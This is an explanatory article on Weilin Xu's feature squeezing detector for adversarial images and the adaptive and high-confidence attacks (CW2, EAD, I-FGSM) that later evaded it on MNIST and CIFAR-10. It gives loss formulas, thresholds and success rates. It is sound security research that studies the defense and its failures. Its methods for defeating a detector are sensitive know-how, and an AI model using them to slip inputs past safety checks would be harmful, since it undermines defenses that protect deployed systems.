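# Adaptive attacks on Weilin Xu's feature squeezing defense

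## How feature squeezing detects adversarial images, and the tests it first passed

Feature squeezing is a method for detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. The detector simplifies the input, for instance by rounding its colors or smoothing its pixels, and compares the classifier's outputs on the original and simplified versions. A classifier that recognizes a photograph of a truck will normally still recognize it with less color detail. An adversarial example tends to depend on such detail, so simplifying it often changes the classifier's output. The detector rejects the image when the two outputs disagree.

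Weilin Xu developed feature squeezing in 2017 with David Evans and Yanjun Qi at the University of Virginia. The three had earlier attacked malware classifiers. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016), they made random changes to malicious PDF files until two classifiers, PDFrate and Hidost, accepted the files as harmless.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that produce them

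The classifiers are neural networks that take in an image and return a probability for each class, with the probabilities adding up to 1. An attacker starts from an image x that the network classifies correctly and looks for a similar image x′ that it misclassifies. An untargeted attack succeeds if x′ is assigned any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if x′ is assigned a wrong class the attacker chose beforehand. In the tests of feature squeezing, the target is either the next class in the list (a 4 for a handwritten 3) or the class to which the network gives the lowest probability.

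How similar x′ is to x depends on the measure of distortion. With pixel values running from 0 for black to 1 for white, L0 counts the pixels that changed, L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel, L1 is the sum of the changes, and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. Raising 100 pixels by 0.1 each and turning a single pixel from black to white both give an L2 distortion of 1. The single-pixel change is larger under L∞ (1 against 0.1) but much smaller under L0 (1 against 100).

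Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, distinguish a static adversary, who is unaware of any defense and uses existing methods unmodified, from an adaptive adversary, who knows the defense and tailors the attack to it. Both have full access to the classifier. A static attack on feature squeezing therefore aims only to fool the unprotected network, and the resulting image evades the detector only by chance.

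The most important attack in this history is CW2, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built to find the smallest L2 change that causes an error. They used it, with sister attacks for L0 and L∞, against defensive distillation, a defense that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks succeeded every time. CW2 treats the search as a minimization problem:

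loss(x′) = ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · J(x′)

The left-hand term is the squared L2 distortion, and J is a penalty for failing to fool the network. In the targeted version, J is the amount by which the highest raw score among the other classes exceeds the target class's raw score, so it falls to zero when the two are equal. An extra setting, the confidence, makes the attack continue until the target class leads by a chosen margin. The constant c sets how much J counts relative to the distortion. If c is too small, the optimizer barely changes the image and the attack fails, and if c is too large, it changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner find the smallest c that works by a modified binary search. For each value, they adjust the pixels step by step, using the gradient to find the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

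### The squeezers

A squeezer is one simplifying operation, and *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) uses three kinds. Bit-depth reduction rounds the colors. To reduce an image to i bits, it multiplies each pixel value by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. With 1 bit the multiplier is 1, so every pixel becomes 0 or 1. If an attacker raises a dark pixel from 0.10 to 0.40, it still rounds to 0 and the change disappears. But if the same increase takes a pixel from 0.35 to 0.65, it rounds to 1 instead of 0, so squeezing enlarges the change from 0.30 to 1.

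The method relies on few pixels being near the middle of the brightness range. This is true of MNIST, a standard set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, which are already mostly black and white. In their first experiments, Xu and colleagues found that rounding to 1 bit lowered accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits only from 99.30% to 99.24%, or six more mistakes in 10,000. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny color photographs in ten classes, the same operation cut accuracy from 92.57% to 34.40%. For color images they chose 5 bits, which leaves 32 levels in each color channel.

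Median smoothing slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. If a 2×2 window holds three black pixels and one white one, the median is black and the white pixel disappears. Edges between large areas mostly survive because the pixels on each side outnumber any stray ones.

For each small patch of the image, non-local means searches a wide surrounding area for similar patches and replaces the patch with their average, which reduces noise while keeping edges sharp. Xu and colleagues use it only on color images because images of handwritten digits contain few similar patches to average.

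Rounding works well against attacks that make small changes to many pixels, since most of the changed pixels still round to their original values. It does little against an attack that turns a few pixels from black to white, but median smoothing removes such specks well. In a workshop version of *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi ran Carlini and Wagner's attacks on MNIST and then rounded the resulting images to 1 bit. Rounding raised accuracy from 0% to 100% on images from the L∞ attack but left it at 0% on images from the L0 attack. On CIFAR-10, 5-bit rounding recovered none of the L0 images, whereas a 2×2 median filter brought accuracy on them to between 85% and 88%.

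A squeezer is not safe on its own, and Xu and colleagues warned against using one that way. An attacker who knows that the system rounds to 1 bit can build an image entirely from pixels at 0.49 and 0.51, which looks plain gray to a person. Rounding turns the 0.49 pixels black and the 0.51 pixels white, so the classifier receives whatever picture the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues therefore compare the classifier's outputs on the original and rounded images, which would differ sharply in this case.

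### The detection score and the threshold

Write g(x) for the classifier's list of probabilities on image x, and s(x) for the image after squeezer s. The detection score is the largest L1 distance between the output on the original and the output on any squeezed copy:

score(x) = max over s of ‖g(x) − g(s(x))‖₁

Suppose a classifier with three classes returns (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) for the original image and (0.96, 0.03, 0.01) for a squeezed copy. The absolute differences are 0.94, 0.94 and 0, so the distance is 1.88. If a second squeezer gives a distance of 0.40, the score remains 1.88. The score can range from 0, when the outputs are identical, to 2, when the classifier is certain of one class before squeezing and of a different class after it.

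The detector rejects any image whose score exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only legitimate images, so that just under 5% of them scored above it. They used half of their data to set the threshold and the other half for testing. Taking the maximum over squeezers assumes that at least one of them will undo any given attack. The drawback is that whichever squeezer damages a legitimate image most also determines that image's score.

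The resulting thresholds differ greatly between datasets. The MNIST threshold is 0.0029, so if the top probability falls from 0.999 to 0.997 after squeezing, the score is 0.004 and the detector rejects the image. The CIFAR-10 threshold is 1.1402, so more than half of the total probability has to move between classes before the detector rejects an image. This threshold has to allow for the fact that squeezing a color photograph changes the classifier's output even when nobody has tampered with the picture.

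### The static tests

Xu and colleagues used eleven static attacks in the paper's main tests. Three are untargeted. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same fixed amount in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. The basic iterative method (BIM) does this repeatedly in smaller steps. DeepFool approximates the boundaries between classes as flat planes and moves the image toward the nearest one. The other eight come from four targeted methods, each aimed once at the next class and once at the least likely class. These methods are Carlini and Wagner's three attacks and JSMA, which changes the most influential pixels to an extreme value. Xu and colleagues ran all eleven attacks on CIFAR-10. They ran ten on MNIST, leaving out DeepFool because it produced images that people could not read, and nine on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000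 classes, leaving out JSMA because it needed more memory than the test machine had. For each dataset, every attack started from the same 100 images, all of which the classifier had labeled correctly.

| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Adversarial examples detected | Legitimate images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit rounding, 2×2 median | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit rounding, 2×2 median, non-local means | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
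| ImageNet | 5-bit rounding, 2×2 median, non-local means | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

The detection rates count only images that had fooled the unprotected classifier. On ImageNet, the detector rejected 8.33% of legitimate images in the test half, more than the 5% the design allowed. Xu and colleagues set the thresholds independently of the attacks, but they chose the squeezers by trying several combinations and keeping whichever did best across this same set of attacks. They recommend combining squeezers to protect against unknown attacks, and the rates in the table probably somewhat overstate how well the detector would do against those.

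A 5% false positive rate is high for a system that sees mostly legitimate images, but lowering it also reduces detection. To compare their detector with MagNet, a rival that relies on a separately trained network, Xu and colleagues lowered the false positive rate to 0.40% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10. Feature squeezing then detected 78.75% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, compared with MagNet's 95.61%, and 61.88% on CIFAR-10, compared with MagNet's 50.46%.

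The averages also hide some very poor results. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught only about 21% of successful FGSM images, and the best single squeezer caught 18.75%. For BIM the best single squeezer caught 55%. On ImageNet the corresponding figures were 35.85% and 55.56%. These are two of the oldest and simplest attacks in the set, and the detector did far better against the more sophisticated ones. Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM and BIM evade detection because they change the image more, while the squeezers are good at removing small changes. That explanation fits FGSM but fits BIM less well. According to the workshop version's measurements, BIM distorted CIFAR-10 images less than Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack did, both in L∞ (0.0078 against at least 0.0122) and in L2 (0.37 against at least 0.45). Yet the detector caught only 52% of the BIM images, compared with at least 97% of the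 Carlini and Wagner images.

### Three versions of the detector

"Feature squeezing" refers to several detectors, because Xu and colleagues revised the design during 2017. In the April 2017 preprint, they tested detection only on MNIST, against FGSM and JSMA. They used two squeezers, 1-bit rounding and median smoothing. The combined score was the largest distance between any two of three outputs, one for the original image and one for each squeezed copy. For each experiment, they chose a threshold to maximize accuracy on a mixture of legitimate and adversarial images: 0.3076 for FGSM with rounding alone (99.74% accuracy), 0.5503 for JSMA with smoothing alone (99.20%) and 0.3612 for both attacks with both squeezers (98.73%).

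In May 2017, Xu, Evans and Qi published a short note on the stronger attacks, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*. They reduced the detector to a single 2×2 median filter and compared the model's output on the filtered image with its output on the original. With thresholds of 0.1147 on MNIST and 0.7423 on CIFAR-10, again chosen for best accuracy, the detector correctly identified 98.80% and 87.50% of images as legitimate or adversarial, but it rejected about a fifth of legitimate CIFAR-10 images. Xu and colleagues stated that they had not considered an attacker who adapts to the defense, and added that such adaptation "appears to be non-trivial".

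He and colleagues had these two texts to work from when they designed their adaptive attack that June. They targeted the preliminary detector, whose two squeezers were 1-bit rounding and the 2×2 filter from the May note. It used the April score, with its three-way comparison, and a threshold of 0.3076. That threshold came from the April experiment with rounding alone, and the April threshold for the two squeezers together was slightly looser.

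Xu, Evans and Qi (2018) presented the published detector, described in the December 2017 text of *Feature Squeezing*, at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in San Diego in February 2018. This version added non-local means, extended the tests to ImageNet, and dropped the comparison between squeezed copies. It also used a more accurate MNIST classifier and the new rule for thresholds, and the MNIST threshold fell from 0.3076 to 0.0029. The workshop version already had this MNIST threshold, with slightly different results on the color datasets. The stricter setting causes more false alarms, rejecting 3.98% of legitimate digits compared with 1.40% for the combined April detector, but an attacker must achieve a much lower score to avoid detection. An MNIST image that scores 0.2 passes the preliminary detector but is about 70 times over the published detector's threshold.

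## The 2017 attack designed around the detector

Xu and colleagues had paired rounding with median smoothing so that each would cover the other's weakness. Warren He and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, including Carlini, used this pairing to test the more general idea that combining several weak defenses produces a strong one. If it did, designers could easily have built strong defenses from the many weak ones already published. The group posted its results in June 2017 and presented a revised version at that year's USENIX Workshop on Offensive Technologies.

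He and colleagues assumed an adaptive attacker. Real attackers often know less about the network, but adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, so an attacker can train a substitute network and make the examples on that. They drew 100 random test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, dropped those the classifier misclassified, and attacked the rest. All their attacks on feature squeezing were untargeted and built on CW2.

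They recorded how often each attack succeeded and how much L2 distortion it needed. The distortion matters because a defense that can always be beaten may still be useful if it forces the attacker to make obvious changes. Measuring it also let them compare the whole detector with its parts.

### Attacks on single squeezers

CW2 needs a gradient, which measures how the classifier's output responds to a slight change in each pixel. Rounding usually removes that response. For example, 1-bit rounding turns pixel values of 0.30 and 0.31 both into 0, so the gradient is zero and the optimizer has no direction to move in.

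He and colleagues therefore ran the optimizer on the unprotected network and used rounding only as a check. After every step, they rounded the current image and tested whether the classifier got the rounded version wrong. They repeated the search from several different random alterations of the original image and kept the successful image with the smallest distortion.

This search does not steer toward images that survive rounding. In the June preprint, He and colleagues wrote that they relied on the optimizer "stumbling across" such images, and warned that the method might not work elsewhere. They also tried Gumbel-Softmax reparameterization, in which the optimizer adjusts the probability that each pixel takes each permitted rounded value, then draws an image from those probabilities. This restores a usable gradient, and it succeeded on every image. But for 1-bit MNIST the average distortion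 was 7.49, nearly twice that of the cruder method, partly because it produces only rounded images, and rounding alone moves an ordinary digit by an L2 distance of 2.57.

Median smoothing was easier to attack. A median filter's output depends on the pixels with the middle values in its window, so a small change to one of those pixels changes the output, and the gradient passes through the filter. Warren He and colleagues wrote their own median filter, put it in front of the network and ran the usual attack on the two as a single model.

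| Defense | MNIST setting | MNIST average L2 | CIFAR-10 setting | CIFAR-10 average L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No squeezing | none | 1.38 | none | 0.214 |
| Rounding alone | 1 bit | 3.86 | 3 bits | 0.945 |
| Median filter alone | 3×3 | 1.29 | 2×2 | 0.205 |
| Preliminary detector | 1 bit and 2×2 | 4.76 | 3 bits and 2×2 | 0.601 |

Every attack on a squeezer or on the detector in this table succeeded on every image. Median smoothing gave essentially no protection. With a 3×3 filter on MNIST, the attack needed slightly less distortion than with no defense at all, and with a 5×5 filter it needed a distortion of only 0.612. A window that large probably wears away the thin strokes of a digit, leaving the smoothed image already close to being misclassified. The 2×2 filter did a little better, requiring a distortion of 1.57.

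Rounding made a real difference on MNIST only at its coarsest setting, 1 bit. With 2 bits, the average distortion fell to 1.69 and the attack succeeded 99% of the time. With 3 or more bits, the distortion stayed between 1.33 and 1.44. On CIFAR-10, rounding to 3 bits more than quadrupled the distortion, but the distortion was very small to begin with.

### The attack on the combined detector

To pass the detector, an attacker needs the unsqueezed image and both squeezed copies to produce nearly the same wrong output. Suppose the network reads a 4 as a 9 with probability 0.60 before smoothing and 0.95 after it, with the remaining probability on 4. Both answers are wrong, but the L1 distance between them is 0.70, so the preliminary detector, which rejects anything above 0.3076, would reject the image.

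Published accounts differ on how the attack dealt with this. In the workshop paper, He and colleagues describe running two copies of the network side by side, one on the image and one on its smoothed version, and giving the optimizer gradients from both. They left the rounded copy out of the gradients but included it when they computed the detection score, and they kept only images scoring below 0.3076. On this description the score serves only to filter candidates. Xu and colleagues instead describe CW2 with an added penalty on the score. In their 2018 conference slides they write the attack as minimizing

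‖g(x′) − t‖ + λ · Δ(x, x′) + k · score(x′)

where g(x′) is the network's output, t is the output the attacker wants, Δ is the distortion, and λ and k set the weight of the second and third terms.

The slides for He and colleagues' talk show that the attack used both a penalty and a filter. They list three goals for the loss function: a wrong prediction, a small change to the image and a low L1 distance between the predictions. The gradients for that distance came only from the original and smoothed branches, and the attacker then tested each candidate on the complete system. Xu and colleagues could have known about the penalty, because He's group had given them the attack code. Their formula simplifies the attack in the other direction by using the full score, which includes the rounded copy, even though that copy could not guide the optimizer.

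On MNIST the attack needed an average distortion of 4.76, which is 23.3% more than for rounding alone, and the resulting images had an average score of 0.209. The experiments that He and colleagues report took up to three minutes per adversarial example. Xu and colleagues later timed this attack at roughly 20 seconds per MNIST image, which is about 60 times slower than ordinary CW2 but still fast enough for an attacker who needs only one image.

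On CIFAR-10, the adversarial examples had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the original photographs, so by the detector's measure the manipulated images were less suspicious on average than the real ones. A few photographs with very high scores could account for much of the 0.225, so a low threshold might still catch many of the adversarial examples. But the thresholds that Xu and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10, 0.7423 and later 1.1402, were far higher than the 0.3076 limit that the attack stayed within.

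### How large the changes are

Dividing an L2 distortion by the square root of the number of values in the image gives a typical change per value. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a distortion of 4.76 is about 0.17 per pixel, or 17% of the range from black to white. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, counting three color channels, so 0.601 is about 0.011 per value. That is less than three steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale, too little for a person to notice.

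The MNIST distortion of 4.76 would be enough to turn about 23 pixels from black to white, roughly a short pen stroke, if the attacker concentrated the change instead of spreading it. He and colleagues call this distortion "still very small", which is hard to accept. The attack also changed digits nearly twice as much as the defense does, since rounding an untouched digit to 1 bit moves it by 2.57. Rounding a CIFAR-10 photograph to 3 bits moves it by 2.27, almost four times as much as the attack did. The result is therefore much stronger for color photographs than for digits, even though MNIST suits feature squeezing better. He and colleagues expected larger images to be even easier to attack, but they did not test any.

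These distortions are upper bounds on what an attacker needs, because each is the average size of the smallest successful changes that one search found, and a better search might find smaller ones. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that the bound for rounding is loose. An image that beats the detector has to fool the network before squeezing and give nearly the same output after rounding and after smoothing. This is harder than fooling the network after rounding alone, yet the attack did it with a distortion of 0.601 instead of 0.945. Images that survive rounding should therefore also exist at about 0.601, but the search aimed at rounding missed them.

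As He and colleagues pointed out in their talk, this argument overlooks that the attacker does not have to fool the strongest squeezer completely. A score of 0.3076 allows about 0.15 of the probability to move from one class to another, so an image that the network gets narrowly wrong could become narrowly right after rounding and still pass. This probably explains only part of the difference between 0.945 and 0.601. That difference is 0.344, whereas an attack on the unprotected network needs only 0.214 to take an image all the way from the right class to a wrong one, and changing the result when two classes are nearly tied should take much less. Perhaps the gradients from the smoothed copy also happened to steer the search toward changes that survive rounding.

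In the same talk, He and colleagues placed the CIFAR-10 result, a 36% drop in distortion, under the heading "Weaker?". The drop is poor evidence that adding a median filter weakened the defense, since most of it probably comes from the search. The 23.3% increase on MNIST also compares two upper bounds, so the true benefit of combining the squeezers could be larger or smaller. This problem doesn't affect the success rates, because finding an image that passes proves that one exists.

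### Whether weak defenses can add up

He and colleagues tested two other combinations. Specialists+1, by Mahdieh Abbasi and Christian Gagné, joins a classifier for all ten digits with 20 specialists that each cover only some of them, and treats low confidence as a sign of attack. He and colleagues picked target classes at random and summed CW2's penalty over every classifier that covered the target. This made the classifiers agree on the wrong answer with high confidence at an average distortion of 3.87, only 6.03% more than the 3.65 needed to fool a single classifier with similarly high confidence. (Their preprint had put the increase at 81.2%, apparently by comparing a targeted attack on the ensemble with the untargeted 1.38 for one network.) They also combined three detectors designed by separate teams, rejecting an image if any detector flagged it. Gong and colleagues had trained a network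 to recognize adversarial images, Metzen and colleagues had trained one on the classifier's internal layers, and Feinman and colleagues had measured how closely the last hidden layer's activity resembled that for ordinary images. He and colleagues treated rejection as an eleventh class for CW2 to avoid, and the distortion on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 with no defense to 0.18. They suggested that combining the detectors helped so little because adversarial examples transfer between them. Of the images built to fool Gong's detector, 96% also fooled Feinman's, as did 92% of those built to fool Metzen's. Gong's and Metzen's detectors were far from redundant, though, since transfer between them was only 43% in one direction and 51% in the other.

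The general claim became milder between the two versions of the paper. In June, He and colleagues concluded that combining weak defenses "is insufficient for defending against an adaptive attacker". The workshop version says that combining them "does not always perform better", and adds that future work may find a combination that does. The milder wording fits the evidence, because three failures show that designers cannot count on combination to produce a strong defense, but not that every combination will fail.

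Feature squeezing is the most informative of the three cases because Xu and colleagues had a good reason to expect its parts to work together. They reasoned about the attacks of the time, which changed either many pixels slightly or a few pixels drastically, but they didn't account for other kinds of change. If a whole patch of neighboring pixels crosses the 0.5 mark, rounding preserves the change, and so does a median filter, because the altered pixels are the majority in their window.

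Meng, Su and colleagues replied directly in *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong* (2020), arguing that the earlier ensembles had failed because they contained too few defenses, "less than 3" by their count. That count is wrong, since He and colleagues had tested three detectors together and an ensemble of 21 classifiers. The argument for diversity is more promising. Meng and colleagues trained 72 classifiers on MNIST, each on images altered in a different way, such as by rotating them, shifting them, or adding or removing noise. Several of their ensembles decided by some kind of vote. The variety often helped against static attacks. The strongest CW2 images cut an undefended classifier's accuracy to 12.78%, but the worst of the 72 classifiers still got 92.83% of them right.

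Meng and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew all 72 classifiers and the voting rule. Their attack picked a classifier it had not yet fooled, changed the image with one FGSM step against that classifier, and repeated this until it had fooled 65 of the 72 or reached a limit on distortion. With the loosest limit, the accuracy of the majority vote fell to 6%. An attacker who knew the classifiers but not the voting rule, and so tried to fool all 72, reduced accuracy to 16%.

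Meng and colleagues stressed that the most effective images took about ten minutes each to make and that the average change was 85% as large, in L2 norm, as the original image. Under tighter limits on distortion, the vote's accuracy stayed above 90%. A separate detector also caught 89.8% of the heavily altered images.

The test was adaptive because the attack used full knowledge of the ensemble, but the method was weak. Each step accounted for only one classifier, and He and colleagues had warned that FGSM can fail where iterative optimization succeeds. An attacker could instead add up the penalties for all the classifiers and minimize the distortion at the same time, as He and colleagues did against specialists+1. This would probably require smaller changes. The 89.8% detection rate is even weaker evidence because the attack was not designed to evade the separate detector, so this was a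 static test of that detector.

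## Two tests of the published detector: the authors' rerun and Sharma and Chen's stronger attacks

He and colleagues had beaten the preliminary detector, which Xu and colleagues replaced before their NDSS paper appeared. Two later tests targeted the published detector. Xu and colleagues ran the 2017 attack on it themselves, using code that He's group had shared. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, strengthened existing attacks until most of the images evaded the detector.

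### The authors' rerun

Xu and colleagues adapted the attack code to their own MNIST classifier and to the published detector. They lowered the score the attack had to stay under from 0.3076 to 0.0029, a limit about 106 times stricter, and kept its other settings. They started from the same 100 digits as in their static tests and added two targeted versions of the attack.

The untargeted attack succeeded on 68% of the digits, compared with 100% against the preliminary detector. Targeted attacks succeeded 44% of the time when the target was the next class and 24% when it was the least likely class. Xu and colleagues attributed the drop to the stricter threshold and the different classifier, but they did not test the two changes separately.

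The authors left CIFAR-10 and ImageNet out of their rerun because they had no version of non-local means for TensorFlow, the software they used. The rerun therefore covers only the dataset that suits feature squeezing best, since the 2017 attack had needed changes that were far less visible on color photographs than on digits. An attacker could in principle handle non-local means the way He and colleagues handled rounding, by checking each candidate image against the complete system.

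Xu and colleagues argued that even these success rates are a poor measure of robustness, because the attack could change any pixel by any amount. An attacker with that freedom can force any classification, though often with an image that looks obviously wrong to a person. This is true, but it also makes the rerun weaker evidence for the detector. An attacker with no limit could replace a 4 with an ordinary 9, and the detector accepts about 96% of ordinary digits, so a perfect search would succeed almost every time. The rates of 68%, 44% and 24% measure how well this particular search worked, and a better one could have succeeded much more often.

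### Limiting the change to each pixel

To get a more realistic figure, Xu and colleagues clipped the attack's change to each pixel. If the attack had raised a pixel by 0.8 and the limit was 0.3, they cut the increase to 0.3. At that limit, which many papers on MNIST use, the untargeted attack succeeded on 1% of digits and the targeted attacks on none.

Clipping a finished example can produce a weaker attack than searching for the best example within the limit. The attack minimized L2 distortion, which allows large changes to individual pixels, and its successful images had average L∞ distortions of 0.79 to 0.89. Clipping those changes to 0.3 removes much of the distortion that made the images succeed. An attacker bound by the limit would include it in the search and spread the change over more pixels.

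The detector may nevertheless be strong at this limit. As Xu and colleagues note, a pixel below 0.20 or above 0.80 still rounds to the same value after any change of up to 0.30. Most MNIST pixels lie in those ranges, so an attacker can alter the rounded copy only through the gray pixels, mainly at the edges of the strokes. In the static tests, BIM searched within a limit of about 0.3, and the detector caught 97.9% of the images that fooled the classifier, but BIM was not designed to evade the detector. Without an adaptive search inside the limit, the 1% figure is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

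### Randomizing the rounding

Xu and colleagues also tried to counter the attack by making part of the squeezing random, since the attack depends on knowing exactly how the detector squeezes an image. They replaced the fixed cutoff of 0.5 for 1-bit rounding with a random one, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625. A pixel the attacker has pushed to 0.52 turns white at a cutoff of 0.50 but black at 0.55. A few such reversals can lift the score above 0.0029.

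| Attack and detector | Untargeted | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack, fixed cutoff | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Original attack, random cutoff | 17.0% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Attack on three cutoffs, random cutoff | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

In the last row, the attacker prepared for the randomness by optimizing against cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together, a range that covers about 89% of the random draws. Most of the protection disappeared, and for the least likely class the attack did slightly better than the original attack did against the fixed detector. Randomness should not make a detector easier to beat, so the original search was probably weak. An image that passes at all three cutoffs also passes at 0.5, so the new attack would probably have exceeded 24% against the fixed detector as well.

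The stronger attack changed the images more. For the three goals, average L2 distortion rose from 2.80, 4.14 and 4.67 to 3.63, 5.48 and 5.76, and Xu and colleagues described many of the resulting images as unrecognizable or suspicious. They gave no false positive rate for the randomized detector. Moving the cutoff also changes the scores of legitimate digits, so the randomness may cause false alarms for ordinary users.

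### Why a confident mistake survives squeezing

Sharma and Chen, of the Cooper Union and IBM Research, used simpler attacks that aim only to fool the unprotected classifier and never use the detector's squeezers or its score. These are therefore static attacks at higher strength, not strictly adaptive ones, although Sharma and Chen did compare different strengths by testing the results on the detector.

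Their main attack was EAD, short for elastic-net attack, which they had developed with three colleagues as a generalization of CW2. In its targeted form it minimizes

loss(x′) = c · J(x′) + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂²

J(x′) = max(highest raw score of any other class − raw score of the target class, −κ)

The new term is the L1 distortion, weighted by β, which Sharma and Chen set to 0.01 on MNIST and 0.001 on CIFAR-10. With β at 0 the attack becomes CW2. With the L1 term, very small changes add more to the loss than they remove, so EAD tends to change fewer pixels by larger amounts. The confidence margin κ is the same setting as in CW2. J falls until the target class leads by κ, then stays at −κ even if the lead grows.

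These leads are in raw scores, which the network converts to probabilities exponentially, so a lead of 10 makes one class e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as another. If the wrong class leads by 30 and squeezing the image reduces that lead by 20, it still leads by 10. On a ten-class problem, the nine other classes then share at most about 0.0004 of the probability, and the detector's score cannot exceed roughly 0.0008.

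Suppose such an image belongs to the first of three classes, and the classifier returns (0.0005, 0.9990, 0.0005) before squeezing and (0.0010, 0.9985, 0.0005) after it. Both answers are wrong, but the L1 distance between them is only 0.0010, below the MNIST threshold of 0.0029, so the detector does not flag the image.

The exponential also explains why the published threshold offers less extra protection than the factor of 106 suggests. If the classifier is almost certain of the wrong class before squeezing, lowering the threshold from 0.3076 to 0.0029 requires that class to lead by only about 5 more points after squeezing. An attacker can gain those points by raising κ.

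### The stronger attacks' results

Sharma and Chen drew 100 random test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used the same classifiers, squeezers and thresholds as the published detector. They did not attack the ImageNet version. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled the classifier and escaped detection.

| Dataset | Attack | κ | Untargeted | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
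| MNIST | CW2 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST | CW2 | 40 | 87% | 97% | 100% |
| MNIST | EAD | 10 | 24% | 7% | 7% |
| MNIST | EAD | 30 | 95% | 97% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | CW2 | 10 | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CW2 | 50 | 96% | 98% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD | 10 | 46% | 10% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD | 50 | 94% | 96% | 90% |

Xu and colleagues raised the confidence of their static attacks because low-confidence examples are easy to reject, but they stopped at κ = 10. At that setting, Xu and colleagues detected every successful CW2 image on both datasets, and Sharma and Chen likewise got no targeted CW2 image past the detector. The high detection rate for CW2 was therefore correct for the strength tested, but it fell sharply when the attacker raised κ further.

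Xu and colleagues had run only the targeted version of CW2. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted version, which can produce whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, got past the detector 32% of the time even at κ = 10, with no increase in strength.

EAD's advantage over CW2 was greatest on MNIST at low confidence. At κ = 20, the untargeted attack succeeded on 80% of digits with EAD and 15% with CW2. EAD's larger changes to single pixels probably help here, because a pixel that moves most of the way from black to white stays white after rounding. On CIFAR-10 at κ = 50, CW2 was ahead by 2 to 4 percentage points for every attack goal in Sharma and Chen's results, although they wrote that EAD did better in all cases.

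Sharma and Chen also tested I-FGSM, another name for BIM, and raised its L∞ limit until its success rate stopped improving. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted attack reached 100% with an average L∞ distortion of 0.070, or about 18 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. It also reached 100% on MNIST, but only with an average distortion of 0.900, and they acknowledged that those digits were clearly distorted.

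### Comparing the two tests on MNIST

The rerun and the stronger static attacks used the same MNIST classifier and threshold, so their results are roughly comparable. Each cell below gives the success rate and the average L2 distortion.

| Attack | Untargeted | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive rerun | 68% at 2.80 | 44% at 4.14 | 24% at 4.67 |
| CW2, κ = 30 | 64% at 3.02 | 67% at 3.97 | 91% at 4.81 |
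| EAD, κ = 20 | 80% at 2.77 | 65% at 3.75 | 78% at 4.12 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 95% at 3.26 | 97% at 4.45 | 93% at 4.77 |

EAD at κ = 30 succeeded far more often than the rerun, with slightly more distortion. At κ = 20 it had a higher success rate and a lower average distortion for all three goals. EAD outperformed the adaptive attack even though it ignored the detector, which suggests that the rerun understated the risk when distortion is measured by L2. One possible reason is that Xu and colleagues kept settings chosen for the looser threshold. Another is that the adaptive attack got no gradient from the rounded copy and could find images that survived rounding only by luck, whereas a large confidence margin makes survival more likely without that gradient.

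Two differences between the tests make the comparison less exact. Xu and colleagues used the first 100 test digits that the classifier got right, while Sharma and Chen picked theirs at random. The distortion averages may also cover different sets of images. Sharma and Chen list distortions even for settings where no image escaped detection, so their averages must include images that the detector caught. This hardly matters at κ = 30, where the detector caught very few images. Even if the five it caught in the untargeted test had zero distortion, the average for the other 95 would be only 3.44. At κ = 20 the detector caught 20% to 35% of the images, so the averages for those that escaped are less certain.

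A fixed margin also overstates how much distortion the static attacks need. He (2018), in *Adaptive and Diverse Techniques for Generating Adversarial Examples*, notes that the official code for high-confidence CW2 never returns a less confident example, even if it finds one. About a quarter of the untargeted EAD images passed the MNIST detector at κ = 10, but at κ = 30 the attack pushes every image to the higher margin. An attacker with access to the detector could try several margins for each image and keep the least distorted successful example.

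### How visible the changes are

Neither test establishes how well the detector would handle small L∞ changes on MNIST. EAD's average L∞ distortion was above 0.9 in every setting that got most of the digits through, more than three times the 0.3 limit that Xu and colleagues consider reasonable. The L2 distortions were also substantial; one of 3.26 is enough to turn about 11 pixels from black to white.

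Sharma and Chen nevertheless described the EAD images as having "minimal visual distortion", based on looking at the sample pictures. Xu and colleagues used digits with similar L2 distortions from their rerun to illustrate how unlimited attacks produce unrecognizable or suspicious images. The two sets of pictures could differ, because L2 doesn't capture everything about how a digit looks. Neither group reported asking people to read the altered digits, which would have been a simple way to resolve the disagreement.

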